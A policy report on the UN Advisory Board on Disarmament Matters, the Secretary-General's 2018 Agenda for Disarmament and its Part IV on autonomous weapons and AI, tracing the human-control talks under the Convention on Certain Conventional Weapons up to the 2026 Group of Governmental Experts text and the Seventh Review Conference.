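# The UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters and the 2018 Agenda for Disarmament

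## What is the Advisory Board, and what part did it play in the 2018 Agenda?

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters is a group of fifteen outside experts who advise the UN Secretary-General on arms control and disarmament. It cannot negotiate a treaty or bind a government, and its chair reports to the Secretary-General in private. On 24 May 2018, Secretary-General António Guterres launched *Securing Our Common Future: An Agenda for Disarmament* (the Agenda), which ranges from nuclear arsenals to conventional arms. Its fourth part covers new weapon technologies, including artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without human intervention once activated. Guterres had asked the Board questions while his staff were preparing the Agenda, and the Board's chair later told states that its answers had contributed to the text.

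### Mandate and members

The UN General Assembly created the Board in 1978, at its first special session on disarmament. The current mandate dates from Assembly decision 54/418 of 1 December 1999. Oosterwijk (2023) describes the working rules in *Celebrating 45 years of the Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, a UN volume of essays by current and former members. The Secretary-General picks members from all regions for their knowledge of disarmament and international security. They meet twice a year, alternating between New York and Geneva, and the chair changes yearly or with the topic. In principle, members speak for themselves and not for their governments.

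The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament talks, lists the board's members for June 2026 in *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). Their backgrounds vary. The chair is D.B. Venkatesh Varma, a retired Indian ambassador. Other members include a former judge of the International Criminal Court, the former EU foreign policy chief Federica Mogherini, the heads of arms control institutions in Beijing, Moscow and Stockholm, and Thompson Chengeta of Zimbabwe, a professor of law and artificial intelligence technologies.

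The Board's second job is to serve as trustees of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva, whose programme of work and finances it approves. Kim (2017), writing for the Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists a third and smaller function, advice on the UN's disarmament information programme. The trusteeship can take a good deal of time. In 2013 and 2014 the members spent long stretches of their sessions on UNIDIR's shortage of money. But it also gives them a role in research on the subjects they advise on, and UNIDIR has worked on autonomous weapons since at least 2014.

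### How the advice travels

The Secretary-General sets the questions. Members then write short "food-for-thought" papers, hear outside experts and arrive at recommendations through debate, usually over two sessions. The chair sends the Secretary-General a private report on each session. Under a 1983 General Assembly resolution, the Secretary-General also gives the Assembly a public summary of the Board's work every year. The summary mostly attributes opinions to "some members" or "several members", so readers can seldom tell who argued for what.

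Other UN bodies negotiate and vote. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has the mandate to negotiate treaties, but it decides only by consensus. In 2018 it could not agree on a programme of work, its presidency told the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee (United Nations, *First Committee 23rd meeting*, 2018). The UN Disarmament Commission only deliberates and recommends, and its agreed outcome of 2017 was the first since 1991. The First Committee can adopt resolutions by vote, though these do not bind states as a treaty would. Autonomous weapons are discussed by a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group also needs consensus.

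The Board is separate from these bodies. It advises only the Secretary-General, who can speak, commission studies and direct UN staff but has no vote in any of the bodies.

### What former members complained about

The Conference's deadlock affected the Board, even though the Board stood apart from it. Olga Pellicer, a Mexican diplomat who served on the Board from 2008 to 2014 and chaired it in 2011, recalls in Oosterwijk's volume that quite a number of members were also their countries' envoys to the Conference, and that its gridlock "spilled over". As chair, she resolved to speak to every president of the Conference, hoping to find room for compromise. She found the grievances, over whom to elect as president and what to put on the agenda, trivial.

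Kate Dewes, a peace educator from New Zealand who sat on the Board from 2008 to 2013, recalls that ambassadors from nuclear-armed and allied states often dominated the discussion with their countries' views. The resulting reports were sometimes the "lowest common denominator" of what members had said. Togzhan Kassenova, a scholar of nuclear politics and a member from 2011 to 2015, adds that political differences sometimes blocked bolder recommendations. The 2013 membership list does include officials from nuclear-armed states, among them China's disarmament ambassador, a senior US State Department official and a deputy director from the Russian foreign ministry.

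Nobuyasu Abe, a Japanese ambassador who was a member in the same years, had a happier experience and valued the chance to talk frankly outside official meetings. The two accounts are compatible, because diplomats appointed in a personal capacity can speak freely but may not do so.

The membership has since changed. Pellicer notes that the practice of appointing Conference ambassadors has mostly ended, and Dewes sees fewer former ambassadors and more academics. The June 2026 list includes no serving envoy to the Conference, although Varma used to be one. Women held eight of the fifteen seats in 2023 and six in June 2026. Members still find it hard to agree. Eghosa Osaghae, a Nigerian political scientist who joined in 2022, writes that the war in Ukraine made the Board's debates on military spending more heated.

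Pellicer also complained about the Board's limited reach. The annual summary goes to diplomats, and Pellicer wanted members to use social media to take their work to the public, above all to young people. There has been less visible change here. The chair's reports were still private in 2023, though the volume of essays is a modest step towards a wider audience.

### Advice on autonomy and AI before 2018

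New technology came onto the Board's agenda in 2013, after members had pressed for subjects beyond nuclear and conventional arms. It began badly. By the account in United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013), drones took over the first discussion and the members struggled to focus on any one aspect of the subject. A subgroup under Fred Tanner, the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, worked on it between sessions, and by June the Board had sorted the systems at issue by the place of the human being:

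- "in the loop": people control the system, which performs tasks they have delegated to it;
- "on the loop": the system can carry out targeting independently while a human supervisor watches and can, in theory, override it;
- "out of the loop": the system can search for, identify, select and attack targets without human control.

The members treated existing armed drones mainly as a matter of obeying existing law, because an operator controlled them. Fully autonomous weapons raised the harder questions of whether they could comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and whether there were ethical limits to letting a machine decide whether a person lives. The members pointed to article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. They also thought that governments had a rare chance to act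 before fully autonomous weapons existed. One stronger view was that technologies nobody had yet developed for military use should be prohibited, with the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent.

The Board's recommendations were milder than that. It wanted the Secretary-General to stress the possible dangers of weapons "whose course of action is determined by machine algorithms", and to consider commissioning a comprehensive study with UNIDIR's help. It also wanted him to promote talks among governments based on that study, either under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or in a new UN forum. Those talks might produce a code of conduct or a road map.

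Talks under the Convention began within a year. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014) describes this as the "acceptance" of the Board's recommendation. This is the Board's own reading and deserves some caution, because the decision belonged to the states party to the Convention. The talks do show that the Board had picked a forum in which governments were willing to meet. In 2014 the Board returned to drones and proposed another study.

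The Board first took up artificial intelligence as a separate topic in January 2017, when it met in Geneva to consider AI's effect on international security. Kim reports that members saw both enormous benefit and a threat in AI, and held that humanitarian law should prevail however AI is used in war. This was a cautious position, since it asked states only to respect law that already bound them. Vladimir Orlov, a Russian member, concluded from the session that new technologies were moving from the periphery to the centre of the Secretary-General's attention, according to a statement that his Moscow institute, PIR Center (2017), released that February.

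### The 2018 sessions

Guterres gave the Board two items to consider throughout 2018. The first was his strategic priorities on disarmament and non-proliferation. The second was recent scientific and technical advances and how they could affect disarmament and security between states.

The Board held its first session of 2018 in Geneva. UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2018) lists the session's two items but gives no date. Vladimir Drobnjak, Croatia's ambassador to the UN and the Board's chair that year, places it before the launch of the Agenda. On 23 March, Guterres told a meeting in New York that he intended to launch a disarmament initiative that would consider the "weapons of the future", according to IISD (2018), a research institute that reports on UN meetings. He launched the Agenda on 24 May at the University of Geneva. The Board's second session ran from 27 to 29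 June in New York, according to a note by the United Nations (2018). The public summary of the year's advice, document A/73/259, came out on 26 July.

Drobnjak presented that advice to the First Committee on 30 October. On strategic priorities, the Board had welcomed the idea of an agenda and asked for items that were "actionable, realistic, achievable and important to every Member State". It wanted disarmament to rank equally with Guterres's reforms of the UN's peace and security work. It also argued that disarmament could support conflict prevention, humanitarian action and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. It hoped that new momentum would move states towards reducing risks and rebuilding trust.

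The members were gravely concerned that frontier science and technology were developing faster than efforts to agree on norms or regulations, and that turning certain technologies into weapons created serious moral, legal and ethical ambiguities. Drobnjak's examples were nanotechnologies, electromagnetic and hypersonic weapons, armed drones, and developments in biology and chemistry. He did not mention artificial intelligence by name, but he spoke of the "growing automation of weaponry" and said new measures were necessary to ensure that humans always keep control over the use of force. The Board also wanted a culture of accountability in cyberspace and greater steps to encourage responsible innovation by industry, engineers and scientists.

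The demand for human control was firmer than anything in the 2013 recommendations, which were for study and dialogue first. But Drobnjak did not say what the new measures should be, whether they should be legally binding, or how much control is enough. He counted 41 key points and recommendations in total but did not say how many concerned autonomy.

### How much of the Agenda came from the Board?

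The June session came almost five weeks after the launch, too late to shape the Agenda's text. PIR Center's *UN Secretary-General will strengthen the strategic role of his Advisory Board* (2018), which reports on Orlov's part in the session, says that the members devoted it to the Agenda that Guterres had already presented. When they met Guterres, the main subjects were nuclear disarmament, non-proliferation and a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

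Drobnjak told the First Committee that the Board's deliberations at its first session had contributed to the Agenda. There is no reason to doubt this, since Guterres had asked for advice on the subject, but Drobnjak named no passage that the Board had supplied. The July summary does not help identify one, because it covers both sessions. Where it agrees with the Agenda, the Board may have influenced Guterres in the winter or spring, or Guterres may have influenced the Board by June. The chair's report on the first session might settle the matter, but it is private.

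Ideas also came from outside the Board. Renata Dwan, UNIDIR's director, told the same meeting that the institute had "engaged heavily" in developing the Agenda. The UN's leadership had spoken about autonomous weapons a year earlier. In May 2017 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, wrote on Guterres's behalf to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), a coalition that seeks a ban, and in June she set out "fundamental concerns" about fully autonomous weapons in a speech in Geneva. Those statements came before the 2018 sessions, but after the Board's discussion of AI in January 2017 and well after its 2013 advice.

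The Board was therefore probably one of several contributors, and on human control it more likely reinforced a concern that Guterres's office already held than introduced it. It is quite possible that the advice of 2013 and 2017 gradually influenced the UN's general outlook, but this is very hard to demonstrate. A typical claim of this kind involves a paper Dewes wrote in February 2008, urging the then Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to speak out for nuclear disarmament. Ban released a five-point plan that October with similar content, but the paper may have been only one of many influences on it.

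### The promise of a strategic role

In the Agenda, Guterres also proposed that the Board could play a fuller part in disarmament negotiations and deliberations by using its existing mandate to suggest studies for discussion. PIR Center reports that he told members at the June 2018 meeting that he had decided to give the Board a strategic role. In October, Michael Møller, the secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament, supported integrating the Board more closely into deliberations and negotiations, as one of several steps that could come before any larger reform of the UN's disarmament bodies (United Nations, *First Committee 10th meeting*, 2018).

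Neither man explained how it would work. Guterres could decide what to ask the Board, but not whom states listen to in a negotiation.

The first test came in 2019, when the Board's topics were how to reduce civilian harm in contemporary armed conflict, and what part the disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation regime could play in managing strategic competition (United Nations, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, 2019). The second is certainly a strategic question, but neither topic was mainly about autonomous weapons. The procedure did not change, with two sessions, two topics and a summary to the General Assembly in July. Oosterwijk's description of the Board in 2023 gives the same procedure and mentions no channel into any negotiation. Guterres could change the scale of the questions by himself, and he later asked the Board for a study of science, technology and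 security that looked ahead to 2045, which is the subject of United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025).

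## What does the Agenda say about autonomous weapons and AI?

Guterres calls the Agenda a "non-paper", a diplomatic term for an informal text without official standing. In the foreword to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), he writes that he does not mean to impose any specific measures on states. The only commitments in the Agenda are his own and those of UN offices. The Agenda has three priorities: eliminating weapons of mass destruction, reducing the harm from conventional arms, and keeping new technology from endangering later generations. Autonomous weapons and AI belong to the third, the subject of the seven-page Part IV, "Disarmament for future generations".

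### Four kinds of concern

Guterres sorts the worries about new weapons into four kinds:

- Legal: some weapons could strain existing rules. With autonomous weapons it may be unclear who is accountable for a use of force, and armed drones give their owners a reason to reinterpret the law.
- Proliferation: gene editing and synthetic biology could make prohibited weapons easier to obtain, and 3D printing could help controlled items to spread unnoticed.
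- Stability: hypersonic weapons could upset relations between rival states, and cyberattacks allow hostile acts too small to justify armed self-defence.
- Ethical: the public may find a weapon repugnant, whatever the law allows.

Autonomous weapons appear by name only in the first group, though Guterres later also raises ethical objections to them. He does not connect them with proliferation, but the Group of Governmental Experts did so three months after the launch. Under its guiding principles, in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider the risk that terrorists will get them.

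### The case on autonomous weapons

Guterres writes that the technology for autonomous weapons already existed in 2018, but that there were "very real doubts" about whether anyone could use them lawfully under any circumstances.

Guterres begins his argument with two older weapons that did part of their work without an operator, the V-1 flying bomb of the Second World War and the anti-personnel landmine. He finds them less troubling because international law limits their use and they behave in reliably predictable ways. The landmine is an awkward example because most states have banned it and, although it predictably goes off under enough weight, no one can predict whom it will hurt.

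A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so its designers cannot list in advance everything it will do. Guterres accepted that such systems had surpassed people at board games and pattern recognition, and that some weapons might become more accurate and harm fewer bystanders. But he warned that an autonomous weapon might also "perform unanticipated or unexplainable actions". This makes weapons reviews particularly difficult, because a state can hardly judge whether a weapon would be unlawful in some situation without knowing how it would behave there.

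*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that three rules of humanitarian law apply to each attack: distinction, proportionality and precaution.

Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. A man with a rifle near a front line may be a soldier, a soldier trying to surrender or a farmer guarding livestock, and a camera may not show which. Proportionality forbids an attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. An army deciding whether it may hit an ammunition lorry beside a clinic must weigh the lorry's military importance against the number of patients in the clinic, and no formula converts one into the other. Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target again, waiting until a market closes, or calling off the attack when a bus pulls up.

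Some violations of the laws of war are easier to test for than others. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) ran language models through simulated conflicts and counted strikes on purely civilian targets as apparent breaches of distinction. Counting strikes on infrastructure that serves both civilians and the military did not show whether those strikes were legal, because that depends on careful assessments of proportionality and precaution.

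Guterres also worries that remote and autonomous weapons could create "perceptions of casualty-free warfare" and so lower the threshold for using force. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may attack sooner. This concern applies even if the weapons break no law. It applies equally to drones flown remotely by human pilots, so human control over each strike would not remove the concern. More capable weapons would probably make the problem worse.

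### What better AI could change

Guterres gives two reasons for doubting that a machine could apply the three rules. The first is that machines in 2018 were still "far from the point" of reliably making the judgements involved. The second is that no weapon could ever do so, because humanitarian law presupposes a human who judges and answers for the result. He states the first as fact but introduces the second with "It has also been argued", which leaves open whether he agreed with it.

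Better AI can make the empirical premise outdated. *WARBENCH* (2026) gave language models 136 military scenarios and scored how well their decisions complied with the law of armed conflict. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 92%. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to suit devices in the field, scored 31%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total, and even the advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when objectives competed. Written scenarios are much simpler than a battlefield, and a model that scores 92% could still cause many unlawful deaths. Still, the premise is clearly weaker than it was in 2018, at least for the largest models. The small model's result may be more relevant to weapons, since a weapon that has lost its communications can use only the computing power it carries.

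A higher score does not affect the claim of principle, because even a machine that applied the rules perfectly could not stand trial. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) describes two versions of this claim. The first is that people must stay in control so that responsibility for a bad outcome can always be traced to a person. The second is that only humans can really apply humanitarian law, because it was written for humans to carry out.

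One reply is that a person still decides to use the weapon, and *Warfare* (2026) suggests that this operator may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. The Group of Governmental Experts likewise affirmed in 2018 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This reply addresses responsibility fairly well, but judgement less well. An officer who launches a weapon at noon to hunt for targets until six cannot weigh the harm to a bus that arrives at three. The main question is whether a judgement made before launch can count as the judgement the law requires for each attack. Better AI might still help indirectly, because if the officer knows how the weapon will treat the bus, the decision at noon can take more of the later events into account.

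Moral objections divide along the same line. Some people object on principle and have no reason to change their minds when the machines improve, while other people's opposition depends on civilian harm or compliance with the law. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, separated the two and measured principled opposition with statements, for example that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

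### The eight actions

Part IV contains eight actions, five of them by the Secretary-General himself. Six bear on autonomy and AI:

| Subject | Who promised | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding new technology | Secretary-General | To raise awareness of what new weapon technologies imply, including through a 2018 report to the General Assembly |
| Understanding new technology | Office for Disarmament Affairs, with UNIDIR | To organise an informal process in which states exchange information and experience on weapons reviews |
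| Understanding new technology | UNIDIR, with partners | To support states' deliberations with impartial and accessible studies |
| Understanding new technology | UNIDIR | To bring states, researchers, civil society and companies together for dialogue |
| Responsible innovation | Secretary-General | To work with scientists, engineers and industry so that they apply technology peacefully and share knowledge responsibly |
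| Human control | Secretary-General | To support states in drawing up measures that keep humans in control of the use of force |

The other two concern cyberspace, where the Secretary-General offers to help prevent and settle conflicts and to encourage states to follow emerging norms.

UN officials could carry out their part of this without any state giving up a weapon or accepting a new rule. Guterres asks more of governments in the surrounding text. He thinks it "prudent" for them not to develop or acquire weapons they may be unable to use lawfully. He wants them to agree quickly on limits to autonomy in weapons, and he calls for broader study of AI in other military systems and how to govern it.

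None of the Agenda's actions covers restraint or this wider military use of AI. Omitting the wider use is more serious, because software that sifts intelligence or suggests targets can shape an attack even when a human fires the weapon. A rule about weapons that attack by themselves would not cover such software.

The request for restraint is also hard to reconcile with Guterres's description of technological change as accelerating with "no sign of slowing". *Envisioning sustainable security*, published by the advocacy group Article 36 in July 2019, criticised UN disarmament debates for presenting innovation as an ungovernable force, which leaves governments feeling that they can do little. The criticism applies only partly to Part IV, because Guterres does ask states to hold back and supports companies that want their technology used only for peaceful purposes.

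### The wording on human control

Guterres worded the action on human control carefully. He will "support the efforts of Member States to elaborate new measures", so states have to make the effort first. The measures may be "political or legally binding", so either a joint declaration or a treaty would satisfy the text. The action calls for human control "at all times", but he does not define control. On the same page he finds agreement only that human "oversight" is necessary, and a person overseeing twenty weapons at once may not control any of them. US policy uses another phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to *Law at the Speed of AI*.

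In his launch speech Guterres mentioned "legally binding arrangements" and left out the political option, according to the transcript in UNA-UK's *Our world is going backwards*. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, took this as support for a prohibition, but a treaty could require human control without banning any class of weapon. In a September 2018 UN statement, his spokesman repeated the promise of support without specifying legally binding or political measures. Guterres went further in 2019, when he told the Group of Governmental Experts that it was time "to deliver". The headline of Scoop's report on this, *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned insists UN*, gives his new position.

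### How campaigners and states reacted

Campaigners welcomed Guterres's offer of support and wanted it to lead to a ban treaty. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018) lists 26 states in favour of a ban. It also recalls that Boutros Boutros-Ghali, as Secretary-General, was an early supporter of the ban on landmines and that Kofi Annan took part in negotiating it. Guterres's offer in the Agenda was more cautious than his predecessors' support for the landmine ban. The campaign did not much mind whether the outcome was a ban or a rule on human control, because it thought that truly meaningful control would have the same effect as a ban.

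A government could support the principle of human control over weapons but oppose a new treaty. The United Kingdom told the Conference on Disarmament on 7 August 2018 that it welcomed Guterres's insistence on human control at all times, according to a meeting summary by UN Geneva (2018). Yet the campaign lists it with France, Israel, Russia and the United States as having rejected negotiations on new law. The two positions are consistent if existing law already requires enough control.

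That was the main argument against new measures. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook chapter by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, reports that Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States preferred to leave things as they were. These states held that humanitarian law already applied in full and that concrete action would be "premature". France and Germany proposed a political declaration. China favoured a ban only on the use of weapons with five features, including that nobody can stop an attack after activation and that the weapon can evolve. Such a ban would not cover most designs. States broadly agreed that humans should keep control, but not on what kind or how much.

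The case for relying on existing law has some merit. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a treaty drafted before states agree on a definition of autonomous weapons could easily cover too much or too little. But existing law leaves each government to review its own weapons and does not require it to publish the result. Guterres's request for more openness about these reviews was a modest response to this problem that did not require a new treaty.

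Some states objected to the Agenda itself. Russia told the Conference that the Agenda reflected only Guterres's personal views, since the General Assembly had not adopted it. China also called it a personal initiative, but praised its proposal for dialogue on new weapon technologies. A week later, according to another summary by UN Geneva (2018), the United States complained that Guterres had reinvented humanitarian law, among other things, as "tools of disarmament". Though general, this complaint bears on Part IV, where Guterres moves from rules about conduct in war to limits on weapons. At the same meeting, Venezuela supported prohibiting autonomous weapons altogether.

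SIPRI's assessment of the whole Agenda, Bauer's *The UN Secretary-General's launch of a new disarmament agenda*, was favourable but wary. Bauer considered the link to new technologies one of the Agenda's real novelties, along with its humanitarian emphasis and its breadth. Most responses from states were positive, but of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only China mentioned the Agenda in the First Committee's general debate. Bauer expected political obstacles and difficulty funding the Agenda. In *The Guterres Disarmament Agenda*, Rydell (2019), a former official of the Office for Disarmament Affairs, also raised the funding problem, pointing out that Guterres had not explained who would pay. Turkey had already urged more capacity for the Office and UNIDIR, which together had to carry out 26 of the Agenda's 40 actions.

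In November 2019, Russia and the United States still maintained that existing law was sufficient, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020). They opposed both political measures and a treaty, the two options that Guterres had offered to support.

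## Have the promises on autonomy and AI been carried out?

UN offices have done much of the work that Part IV promised, including regular reports, studies, workshops and support for the talks on autonomous weapons. Governments have not accepted any new binding limit on these weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing a document on the subject, without deciding whether it should be a treaty.

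### How the UN tracked its own progress

After the launch, the UN turned the Agenda into an implementation plan of 40 actions, each with steps and a public status. Governments and regional organisations could sign up as "champions" or "supporters" of an action. The plan's web page, *Securing our common future, An Agenda for Disarmament*, describes this as an active leadership role. A government could fill it with political or financial commitments, or simply with "active engagement". A state could therefore back an action without paying for it or changing its own policy. The page lists its last update as 5 November 2021, so it does not cover the most important years of the talks on autonomous weapons.

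The statuses tracked work on each action rather than its results, so a completed action on human control would not show that any state had accepted a limit. Bauer found that in January 2019 the statuses ranged from "action not available yet" to implementation in development or in progress. Outside reviews are scarce. Bauer considered the statuses useful for monitoring, but assessed them within a year of the launch, too early to judge what the plan had achieved.

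The Agenda still features in the UN's planning. According to a United Nations budget document (A/80/6), the Office for Disarmament Affairs will be guided by existing frameworks, such as the Sustainable Development Goals, and also "informed by" the Agenda. The Agenda now looks more like background to the Office's work than a programme with deadlines.

### Reports, studies and workshops

UNODA lists the report on new technology that Guterres had promised for 2018 as A/73/177. Another followed in 2019, and the series was still running in 2025. According to UNODA's *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* (2020), the Office produced an enhanced version of the 2020 edition specifically to carry out Action 24, the plan's action on awareness. The General Assembly had also requested that edition in a resolution, so the Agenda was only one reason for it.

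The reports' main warning has barely changed since 2020, when Guterres wrote of "growing concerns" that science and technology were outpacing the capacity of governance to understand and manage the risks (United Nations, 2020). The 2024 and 2025 reports have almost the same sentence, with "continuing" in place of "growing" (United Nations, 2024, 2025). Governments have been able to read this warning for at least five years, so lack of awareness is probably not holding them back.

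A newer UN tracker follows the Pact for the Future, adopted by states in 2024. Its entry for these reports, the United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, has the same weakness as the older plan. It marks the 2025 milestone as completed because the Office prepared and issued the report, which does not show whether any government acted on it.

UNIDIR had promised studies and dialogue. Its *A Landmark Forum for AI Governance in Security and Defence* lists some of the institute's output, including draft guidelines for national strategies on military AI, a study of 18 military uses of AI outside weapon systems, and a study of gender and autonomous weapons. The institute kept its promise, although it had begun working on autonomous weapons four years before the Agenda.

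The promise on responsible innovation led to a project that the Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) ran with SIPRI and the European Union. UNODA reports that in its second year, the project held workshops in Estonia, Portugal and Belgium for people who work on civilian AI. UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* explains that the project exists because technical experts are often unaware that others could misuse their work in ways that threaten peace, or are unsure what they can do about it. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) gives them ways to evaluate and reduce that risk during research.

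The handbook covers the diversion and misuse of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors", a narrower subject than the Agenda's promise, which concerned the peaceful use of technology in general. It has little to offer engineers at a company that openly sells targeting software to its own government, because such sales are not diversion.

The Office promised exchanges on weapons reviews in 2018. Whatever it has arranged since, the United States and India still saw a need for more in September 2026. The United States called for voluntary exchanges on how states apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, and India wanted a forum for sharing best practices, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States and France also said that states had not settled how to review modified weapons. This gap is a problem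 for machine learning systems because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after it has passed its review.

### The talks on human control, 2018 to 2025

The action on human control is the one that could lead to new rules for weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts drew up ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the states party to the Convention endorsed them that November. Under the eleventh, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that weapons comply with international law. The principles are not binding, and "human-machine interaction" is a much looser phrase than "human control".

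Guterres, who already wanted a ban in 2019, moved faster than the states. In July 2023 he published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief with 12 sets of recommendations, including one on preventing the weaponisation of emerging domains, according to CADE's *Digital technologies in UN Secretary-General’s Policy Brief*. He called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. The 2026 date was for finishing the treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it in one place as a deadline for launching negotiations and in another as a hope for a binding deal.

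Guterres could not impose a deadline on the Convention, where any state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch (2022), which campaigns for a treaty, complained that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate new law there. In November 2023 the parties agreed as a compromise that the Group would formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reproduced in CCW, 2025). The instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or something else, a choice Guterres had also left open in 2018.

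States that wanted faster progress also used the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. At the Assembly's request, Guterres compiled governments' views on definitions, risks, benefits and next steps in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024). Informal consultations followed in May 2025, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the speakers. Later that year the Assembly called on the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour.

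The Assembly's First Committee went further on 29 October 2026 and urged the parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote shows that few governments openly oppose negotiations, but the resolution cannot override the Convention's consensus rule.

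### What the September 2026 text contains

The Group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), carried a warning that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole. On the last evening, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock". The report is officially dated 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day.

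The text first describes what it covers as a weapon combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Before the adoption, In den Bosch told a meeting that this depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. A system is not covered if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose both the specific target and the time. For example, a weapon would not be covered if an officer chose one column of tanks and decided when to strike it. The weapon would be covered if the officer set it to attack any tanks it found in a valley, because it would then select which tanks to attack.

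The working description is real progress, although states may still revise it. In 2018 the lack of an agreed definition was one of the better arguments against starting work on a treaty, and the United States said in September 2026 that agreement on one had "long eluded" the Group.

The text also affirms that compliance with humanitarian law requires control and human judgment. By the account in 日本時事新聞, it calls on states to:

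- use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable a weapon;
- guard against bias in data and AI models, and against people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

An officer who launches an autonomous weapon at noon cannot foresee whether a bus will arrive at three. Limits on how long and over what area the weapon operates make such surprises less likely. But the text specifies only "appropriate" limits, so one army could choose ten minutes and another ten hours.

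### What was weakened, and who objected

Before the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and warned that a weaker text would undo their progress. The final text was weaker than the draft, and Human Rights Watch later reported that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The Group removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the text's scope from all international law to humanitarian law.

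The last of these cuts concerns the central point of Guterres's 2018 warning about unpredictable weapons. In den Bosch says that the measures for reducing risk still rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. This requirement preserves part of the idea but is a weaker safeguard, because an army can understand that a weapon is erratic and still use it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, had wanted more than the draft offered. ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. The September text contains neither ban, and the ICRC concluded that the Group had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law.

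In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result", while Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down". Austria's delegate, who wanted a treaty, told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but that the common understanding was "no minor feat". The delegate's mixed assessment seems about right. Despite its criticism, Human Rights Watch thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

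The states that resisted a treaty had different reasons. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. Letting each state decide would make a requirement for human control very hard for anyone else to check. India worried about stigmatising new technology and impeding legitimate research.

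Turkey was willing to join the consensus only on certain understandings. It said that the word "must" in the text describes duties a state already has, and that Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, takes on no new duty to review its weapons. It also did not accept that human control means constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and it opposed using the text as a step towards a treaty. If other governments read the text the same way, agreeing to it has committed them to almost nothing new.

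Support for a treaty grew nonetheless. In September 2025, 42 states told the Group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties, a majority. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The three counts measure slightly different things, so the growth is probably less steep than the figures suggest.

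### The November 2026 decision

The Convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference, where they had to decide what the Group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, a binding addition to the Convention. They wanted 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year.

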